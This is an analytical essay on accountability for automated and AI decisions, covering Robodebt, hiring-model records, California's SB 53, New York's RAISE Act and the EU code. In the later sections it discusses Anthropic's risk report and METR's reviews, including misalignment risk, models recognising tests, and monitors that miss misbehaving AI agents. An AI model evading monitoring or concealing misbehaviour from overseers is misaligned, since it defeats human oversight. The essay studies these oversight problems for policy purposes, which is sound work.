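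Robodebt also suggests that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues may expect too much from having humans give reasons for their decisions. A duty to give reasons improves decisions only if officials worry more about the reader's judgment than about disappointing their superiors. The officials who misled the Ombudsman and their own colleagues were explaining themselves to other people, but much of the social pressure on them came from above. Ministers wanted savings, and the Royal Commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" that spread down through the departments.

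### Accountability without an explanation

An auditor could have stopped Robodebt without explaining any individual debt. The auditor could have drawn 200 debts at random, obtained payslips from employers and recalculated what each person owed. If 120 had been wrong, that would have been reason enough to suspend the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, and said agencies should make their business rules available to independent experts.

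Such an auditor must gather evidence independently, or officials could mislead it as they misled the Ombudsman. Checking the figures also isn't enough to establish whether a debt is lawful. The neighbour's $5,525 debt would pass the audit because the amount was right, even though the department had demanded it without evidence. If the auditor did find 120 wrong debts, somebody would have to explain what caused them so that the department could repair the system and safely start again.

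Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm it causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. It would have spared the claimants from proving what particular officials knew, the hardest part of their second case. It could also have changed the department's incentives. Without liability, the department gains from every wrong debt that somebody pays. Suppose asking an employer for pay records costs $100, half of all averaged debts are wrong, and each wrong one costs $1,000 in compensation. Skipping the inquiry would then cost an average of $500 per debt, so the department would save money by asking.

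The 2026 settlement similarly lets people who paid money towards debts calculated wholly by averaging take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss. But taxpayers fund these payments, often a decade after the decision, so the threat of compensation may have worried officials less than it would worry a company's owners.

Strict liability is also hard to apply when there is no agreed right answer. The woman in the worked example can prove that she owed nothing, but a rejected job applicant can rarely prove that she should have got the job. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. It covers only injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not compensate most people for a false debt or a lost job.

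Putting the burden of proof on the department would have protected people who never replied. If the department had needed pay records for the relevant fortnights before collecting anything, Amato would have kept her tax refund even though its letters went to the wrong address. At a hypothetical $100 per inquiry, asking about all 433,000 people would have cost about $43 million, a small fraction of the scheme's eventual cost. Some employers would have closed or lost their records, so the government would have had to write off some genuine overpayments. Those losses seem acceptable to avoid taking money from people who owed nothing.

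Australian law already put this burden of proof on the government, and the department ignored it for four years. A rule about proof therefore needs a safeguard that works before anyone reaches court. The Royal Commission recommended that staff generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, but this would not have helped Amato, who didn't know she had anything to dispute. A safer rule would prevent officers from sending a demand or seizing a refund until they had recorded evidence of the person's earnings for each fortnight.

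### When the body that must explain lacks the evidence

The department did not hold Amato's pay records, but it could compel the café to provide them. A company that makes decisions with somebody else's AI may have no such power. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong* describes decisions that pass through models, data sources and business rules controlled by different companies. Customers of an AI service often record what they send and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the threshold that turned a score into a rejection.

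Suppose an employer's hosted hiring filter rejects an applicant in April, and the supplier replaces the model in June. When the applicant complains in September, the employer has only her application and the result, "reject". Running her application through the new model would show only how that model treats it. The employer can't truthfully explain the rejection, and the supplier may no longer be able to either.

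Logging duties under the AI Act will help, but they do not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027. Even then, a log that records only inputs and outputs would not explain the April decision.

In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, Rana (2026) proposes that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over a system's design and data, and with its exclusive access to the evidence people need to challenge a decision. One of her examples is iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The rule was simple, but rejected applicants would have had no way to see it.

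Rana's proposal is a sensible way to divide responsibility between companies, but the applicant should not have to work out that division herself, because she dealt only with the employer. If she has some evidence of discrimination and the employer cannot reconstruct its decision, a court could presume that the decision was improper and require the employer to prove otherwise. The employer could then seek compensation from the supplier under their contract.

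This might be harsh on a small employer that has to accept a large supplier's standard terms, so the law should also require the supplier to keep the necessary records and hand them over when someone challenges a decision. In the hiring example, the supplier could store the model version, the instructions and the threshold with each application until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

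## Disclosure laws for AI developers: what the public and regulators can learn

The Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after relying on officials to describe their own scheme. California and New York rely on AI developers in much the same way. Their laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly let developers decide how safe a model has to be and require them to publish their safety policies and assessments. These documents are meant for regulators, researchers, journalists and anyone a model could harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

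### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. The law does not cover a model that unfairly rejects job applicants.

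*SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a company can comply by stating that it used none.

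Developers may redact these documents without official approval to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, but the state may share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies. Large developers also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Office depends on the companies' own summaries, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model.

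Penalties can reach $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and far less for the biggest. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. But he cannot penalise a company for writing an undemanding framework and following it.

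This gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53. Developers should be free to adopt better safety tests, but SB 53 already lets them change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the need for flexibility does not fully explain the second document.

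### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

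| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; fines under the Act possible since 2 August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
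| What the regulator sees | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Incident reports, generally within 72 hours | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Outside evaluation | Developer must say whether it took place | Much the same | Normally expected for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

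New York will have an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The EU's regulator, the AI Office, has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and have the European Commission restrict or withdraw the model. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to companies that did not sign the code, such as Meta.

The AI Office comes much closer than California's agencies to being a forum in Bovens's sense. But the public, even in Europe, may learn less from a company's disclosures under the code than from those under SB 53, because the code lets companies send their full reports to the AI Office and leave sensitive commercial information out of the summaries they publish.

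### Whether Washington will override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's draft was not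 clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would displace.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. So SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to start in January. A federal power to block models would fill the largest gap in both, since neither law lets the state stop a release just because the model is dangerous. But officials would need good evidence to use that power, and Congress would weaken the power if it abolished the duties that produce some of that evidence.

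### What the public could learn from Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, under its voluntary policy, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. The report goes far beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires, so it is a favorable case for judging what disclosure can achieve.

One subject of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The report breaks its argument into claims that readers can examine one at a time, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

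Outsiders could learn a good deal from the public version about what had gone wrong and how the company reasoned. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's commentary, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the section on chemical and biological weapons, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other incidents from Anthropic's report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

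### What a privileged reader added

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published METR's assessment of the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

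A careful outsider could probably have reached most of these conclusions from the published argument. The reason for the low risk is especially important, and a reader who sees only the word "low" would miss it. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the assurance may not hold for the next model.

The finding about monitoring was different because it depended on evidence that outsiders could not see. Suppose a company publishes eight cases in which its monitors caught a misbehaving AI agent and withholds four in which they did not. The public sees eight successes in eight cases, when the full record is eight in twelve. The company may not have meant to mislead anyone, since it should keep attackers from learning how to evade its monitors. But even true examples and honest redactions can make the monitoring look better than it is. The company could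 correct this by publishing the number of failures while keeping the details secret.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they may have misread examples that Anthropic's staff could have explained. Even so, reading the unredacted text alone lowered their opinion of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

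Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written after METR had read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, found the evidence generally clear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The public cannot tell from a redacted document alone whether the redactions matter.

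Access can also reveal that a company has reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The claim relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

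### Just under a factor of two

METR had much more access for its next assessment, in which it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August to October, it saw results for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

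*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Publicly, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

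The public statement accurately reflected the company's central estimate but left out how close it was to two. This may have mattered, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk was low. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not help here. The Attorney General would have to show that readers were materially misled about catastrophic risk, and a company has a defense if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

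METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, publicly said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

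That argument is reasonable, because a rival that learned how to speed up its research might make the risks worse, and publishing everything could then defeat the purpose of a safety report. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret, and it made the final decision itself, as SB 53 allows developers to do. By contrast, when CK's credit agency claimed secrecy, the CJEU required it to show the material to an authority or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

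### Who chooses the privileged reader

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

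METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that it doesn't merely approve what the company tells it. Gyges is right, however, that METR lacks authority. It can tell Anthropic that its monitoring is weak, but it cannot order the company to improve it or to delay a model. Anthropic's veto over the October review was also a problem, even though the company didn't use it. A company with a veto can publish the reviews it likes and suppress the others, and the public may never learn that the others existed.

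In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. She says companies could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

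Redactions as extensive as those in the November assessment defeat much of this purpose. The state therefore has good reason to appoint an examiner who can read the full report and decide which redactions are justified. The examiner would still have to keep some information secret, and the public would have to trust her, but the company would not have chosen her and could not veto her findings.

### When a state may compel a company to speak

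Unlike European companies, American companies can challenge disclosure laws under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what they must say. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

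Laws requiring factual disclosures about products and services face an easier constitutional test, which comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and many clients would not know the difference. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that customers benefit from such facts and that a seller has little legitimate interest in withholding them.

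Lower courts have since accepted other purposes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about radio-frequency exposure. But the Supreme Court had limited the test the year before in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, where California had required some pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The test did not cover those notices because they were not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

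*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) applied these limits to a transparency law. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law. The lower court used the Zauderer test and refused to block it, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the reports were not commercial speech because they required a company to express its views on contested political questions, not just describe what it was selling. It then applied strict scrutiny and found that the disputed provisions would probably fail because California could have required less. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

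The ruling does not protect every policy that a company would prefer not to disclose. A platform that must publish its existing terms of service is telling users the conditions of the service. If it must also explain what it considers extremism, it has to take a position in a political argument.

### xAI's challenge

The next major test concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a high-level summary covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material.

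Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, days before California's training data disclosure law (AB 2013) took effect. It based its challenge on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief (quoted in Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California's response was due in mid-July and supporters' briefs were due a week later, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

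On speech, California argues that the law requires developers to disclose factual information that helps consumers choose between models, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what anyone can know about these systems, and that transparency laws help people make political decisions as well as consumer ones.

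That second purpose may work better as a policy reason for the law than as a legal defence of it. The more California presents the summary as a contribution to public debate, the less it resembles the disclosure in Zauderer, a line about court costs that was missing from a lawyer's advertisement. xAI can also point out that AB 2013 applies whether or not a company has advertised deceptively, and that few people choose a chatbot by its training data.

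California has the better argument on most of the twelve topics. The dates when a company collected its data, for example, are facts about its own product, and stating them does not commit the company to an opinion. Saying whether the data include copyrighted material is more awkward, because the answer could help someone suing the company, but a fact is not controversial under the Zauderer test simply because it is embarrassing or expensive to admit. xAI's case is stronger on topics that call for explanation, such as how the data serve the system's intended purpose.

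xAI's other main argument is that the law destroys its trade secrets. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

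Monsanto had given the government safety data in order to sell its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted them while a statute promised confidentiality, but not if it had known then that the government might disclose them. AI developers, too, could have expected disclosure once California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, but the law also covers systems released since 2022, whose data they may have gathered before it was enacted. A 2002 federal appeals court decision also favours xAI. It struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, even though the state wanted to protect health.

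Whether AB 2013 does the same harm depends on how much detail it requires. If a developer writes, "We used public web pages, licensed news articles and computer code, collected between 2019 and 2025," a competitor learns almost nothing. If the developer had to list each dataset and its share of the total, a competitor could copy much of its method. Weld (2026) reports in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law* that Judge Bernal found xAI had not shown that the law would affect its trade secrets. The statute's requirement of a "high-level summary" supports his finding, although a duty to name sources could reveal a valuable supplier. Allowing vaguer summaries makes the law easier to defend but also makes the summaries less informative.

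### Facts are easier to compel than verdicts

SB 53 might face similar objections. An incident report that gives the date and nature of an event is mostly factual, but a risk assessment requires judgment, and METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how well the evidence supports such judgments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule requiring online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments would have gone to the state, not the public. Sending risk reports only to a regulator would therefore not necessarily avoid First Amendment scrutiny.

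SB 53 should be easier to defend in court because whether a model can help someone make a weapon is a question about what a product can do, not about which speech is harmful. The law also lets developers reach their own conclusions. But courts might still treat a required assessment of catastrophic risk as an opinion, especially while scientists disagree about how to measure that risk.

The evidence that would have helped outsiders most in Anthropic's case was largely factual. A state could require a developer to publish how many known incidents its monitors had missed, over what period, and how serious they were. These figures would fit the Zauderer test better than a statement that the overall risk is low, and they would be of little help to competitors. The developer could show the incidents themselves to a state examiner, who could check that the count was complete.
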